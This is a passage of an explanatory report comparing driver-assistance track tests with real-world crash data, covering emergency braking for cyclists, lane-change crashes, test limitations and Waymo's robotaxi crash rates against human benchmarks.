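| Car and cyclist travelling along the same road | 29% fewer | 4–47% fewer |
| Car and cyclist on crossing paths | 5% fewer | 26% fewer to 21% more |
| All | 9% fewer | 23% fewer to 8% more |

The system worked in the situation it was designed for and had little or no effect elsewhere. Crashes with cyclists riding along the road made up about a third of the total, so preventing 29% of them would reduce all cyclist crashes by about 10%, close to the measured 9%. A test of cyclists riding ahead would have predicted the 29% reasonably well but would have been a poor guide to cyclists' overall safety, which is a good reason to test several types of encounter, as Euro NCAP does.

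Two other estimates cover systems with a wider range of abilities. In Sweden, cars with cyclist detection had a 21% lower risk of hitting a cyclist, according to USDOT's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024). PARTS found that AEB with pedestrian detection prevented 8.5% of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (3.6–13.2%), and 10.0% of those with fatal or serious injuries (1.5–17.8%). PARTS did not separate cyclists from pedestrians, and some of these cars probably could not detect cyclists, so its figures are weak evidence about cyclist detection.

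### Lane changes and cut-ins

None of these field studies measures how well driver assistance handles a cut-in. PARTS left out sideswipes because police reports did not show which vehicle had left its lane. It also did not study adaptive cruise control (ACC), the system Euro NCAP scores in its cut-in tests.

Blind-spot warning has a better record, but it helps the driver changing lane, not the driver behind. Anowar and colleagues cite a study of 26 US states in which cars with the warning had 14% fewer lane-change crashes (interval 2% to 24% fewer) and an estimated 23% fewer lane-change crashes with injuries (interval 44% fewer to 6% more). For lane-keeping assistance and fatal sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the interval ran from 34% fewer to 47% more, too wide to be useful.

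The only direct evidence about the car behind the one cutting in is that early AEB seemed to prevent a smaller share of crashes with lane-changing vehicles than of ordinary rear-end crashes. It is therefore unknown whether a car that passes Euro NCAP's cut-in tests has fewer cut-in crashes.

### Do higher scores mean fewer crashes?

Track tests seem to identify which types of vehicle are harder for AEB to handle. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes a study of more than 160,000 crashes, which found that the systems reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41%, and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%. In IIHS track tests, the systems also performed worse with motorcycle and truck targets than with car targets.

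This supports using those targets, but it compares types of target, not car models. Linking ratings to crashes would require comparing models with different scores, and there are too few cyclist crashes to do that. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 crashes per model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a model that prevents 20% of cyclist crashes and one that prevents 10%. The Subarus with EyeSight had 242 cyclist crashes across six model lines and seven years.

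For rear-end crashes, distinguishing a 50% reduction from a 40% reduction takes only about 500 crashes per model. PARTS has 115,223 such crashes involving cars with AEB, spread over at most 168 models, so it probably has enough data to check whether higher-scoring models do better on the road. PARTS groups its results to keep manufacturers anonymous, but publishing them by rating band without naming models might answer the question and preserve that anonymity.

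### Predictions and later results

Researchers have seldom predicted the benefit of a particular system and then measured it on the road. The closest comparisons involve similar systems but different sets of crashes:

| System | Predicted by simulation | Later observed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB, rear-end crashes | 3–8% of crashes prevented; 29–50% fewer drivers with moderate or worse injuries | 49% fewer crashes; 55% fewer with moderate or worse injuries |
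| Lane departure warning | 29% fewer crashes from drifting out of the lane | 11% fewer relevant crashes in one study; 2% fewer crashes from leaving the road in PARTS, which could be chance |

The predictions come from studies cited by Anowar and colleagues. The rear-end simulation used 1,396 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, whereas PARTS counted all police-reported crashes, many of them minor and easier to prevent. Some crashes that became milder in the simulation would also have been too minor to appear in police records. These differences probably explain much of the gap in crashes prevented. The injury predictions were closer, though somewhat low.

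Lane departure warning did worse than predicted. It depends on drivers leaving it on and responding to it, and PARTS cites research showing that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features PARTS examined. The best results from the German simulation of AEB for cyclists, around 90%, also seem doubtful given the 21% measured in Sweden, although the simulation covered only certain intersection crashes.

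### How tests can overestimate or underestimate safety

Tests overestimate safety most clearly for driving in the dark. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) reports that AEB reduced the risk of pedestrian crashes by 32–33% in daylight or under street lights, but not on unlit roads at night. In *Effects on crash risk of automatic emergency braking systems*, Kullgren, Amin and Tingvall found no reduction in crash risk in the dark for pedestrians or cyclists in Sweden. Euro NCAP's standard cyclist tests take place in daylight, so a car could score well in them and give cyclists no protection at night.

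PARTS found no significant effect of lighting on AEB for pedestrians and cyclists, but its statistical check was so strict that it could easily have missed a real difference.

The evidence on AEB in rain is less clear. PARTS found that AEB prevented fewer rear-end crashes in bad weather, but Kullgren and colleagues measured a 53% reduction in cyclist crashes in rain, fog and snow. The margin of error was 31 percentage points, so the true reduction could be as low as 22%, close to the Swedish average for all conditions. The result therefore doesn't show that AEB works better in the rain.

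Real cyclists also look more varied than the dummy. A cargo bicycle or a recumbent has a different outline, so a system may be slower to recognise it. road.cc quotes IIHS president David Harkey on tests suggesting that high-visibility clothing may also make people harder for some systems to recognise. Few police reports describe the bicycle or the clothing, so field studies can't easily measure either effect.

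Manufacturers can also tune a system to the conditions of a test, a temptation that Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, acknowledges in Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers 'gaming' crash tests with real-world testing*. Euro NCAP makes tuning harder by choosing speeds and impact locations at random, but manufacturers still know the range of possible values and what the targets look like.

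Tests can underestimate safety because they leave out the driver's response. In most AEB tests, a robot keeps the car heading for the target, but many real drivers brake when they hear the warning. In the study that found a 50% reduction in striking crashes with warning and AEB together, a warning alone reduced them by 27%. A car that brakes too late on the track may still prevent crashes if its warning comes early enough.

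Field studies can also underestimate a system. The PARTS data showed whether a vehicle had factory-installed AEB, but not whether it was on. If AEB was off 10% of the time, the measured reduction of 49% would mean a reduction of about 55% while it was on. The lower figure better reflects the system's effect on public safety, but the higher one is fairer to compare with a track test, where the system is always on.

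### Waymo's record by crash type

Automated driving systems (ADS) offer a more direct comparison, because no driver can switch them off or brake for them. Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

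| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Sideways contact, including lane changes | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |

The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, not uncertainty in the expected number. The comparison includes all the crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

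The reductions for cyclists and lane changes are large, and chance cannot explain them. Waymo's robotaxi avoided the target in every track run, including a cut-in from 3 m ahead, but on the road it still had 9 injury crashes with cyclists and 12 with sideways contact. The perfect track result is therefore consistent with the vehicle being much safer, but does not mean it will never crash in the same situations.

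Like NHTSA's crash counts, these categories do not show how many of the crashes were cut-ins.

Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement of the four. Smart Cities Dive, citing an IIHS study, reports that Waymo's vehicles ran into other vehicles at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, but were struck from behind at a rate only 40% lower. A robotaxi has less control over whether the driver behind hits it than over whether it hits the car ahead. Tests in which only the vehicle under test can cause a collision leave out much of this remaining risk.

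Waymo's earlier results passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (87–99%) and significantly fewer with cyclists. The newer figures use the same methods over almost five times the distance.

### How the human benchmark works

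Waymo estimates the expected number of human crashes in five steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts the vehicles in those crashes and divides by the miles that such vehicles drove.
3. It raises the rate of injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its robotaxis drive most.
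5. It multiplies the result by its own mileage.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes avoids a common mistake in comparing human drivers with robotaxis. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a robotaxi's, because a robotaxi's mileage does not include that of the other car. Counting crashes would almost halve the human rate, since US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

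The correction for unreported crashes uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74% overall and from 86% to about 80% for cyclists, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes does not depend on the correction.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, which puts fewer people at risk and can lower the injury rate even if the car drives no better (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, which depend much less on passengers, also fell by 82%. This is a good answer for cyclists, who are outside the car anyway, but a less complete one for crashes between vehicles, where fewer people can get hurt if the robotaxi is empty.

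The average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. Waymo argues that the average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study did not separate out careful drivers, the standard that UN rules set for an ADS.

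An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller overall benefit. It used the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles.

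IIHS counted many minor crashes, but among crashes with injuries it found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This agreement makes the injury result much stronger, although both analyses use Waymo's reported mileage. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage, so the results apply only to Waymo.

Waymo's comparison also covers only city streets. It leaves out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The UN's cut-in rule and Euro NCAP's 120 km/h case are both about motorway driving, so Waymo's record does not yet show whether a vehicle that passes those tests is safer on a motorway.

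### How many miles are enough

The rarer a type of crash, the further a fleet has to drive before its record means anything. Suppose human drivers have one crash of some type per 10 million miles. If an ADS were exactly as safe, the chance of it having none would be:

chance of no crash = e^(−miles ÷ 10 million)

Human drivers average one such crash every 10 million miles. An ADS with the same crash rate has a 37% chance of driving that far without one, so a clean record at that distance is unremarkable. The chance falls to 5% at 30 million miles, so an ADS that has driven that far without such a crash is no worse than human drivers, with 95% confidence. In general, a fleet needs to drive three times the human distance between crashes, without a crash, to show this with 95% confidence.

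Every crash raises the requirement:

| Crashes of this type so far | Miles needed for the same conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

These are minimum distances, and even an ADS that is safer than human drivers may need to drive farther to show that it is no worse. An ADS with half the human crash rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million miles without a crash. It would need to drive about 195 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is no worse than human drivers.

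Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, according to The Verge Today (2026). At 4 million, it would take seven and a half weeks to drive 30 million miles and almost a year to drive 195 million. The software changes during that time, and Waymo's published figures combine all versions. Waymo says separate figures for each version would cover too few miles for reliable statistics, and it relies on tests and simulation to check each release before use. If a new version has a fault that causes only rare crashes, the fault could therefore go unnoticed in the combined figures for some time.

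Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. The US had 40,901 road deaths in 2023 over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or roughly one per 78 million miles. By the same rule, a fleet would need about 235 million miles without a death to show it was no worse than this average. The calculation is rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, where crashes are often more severe than on city streets. Waymo has driven more than 235 million miles, but says it still has too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it operates.
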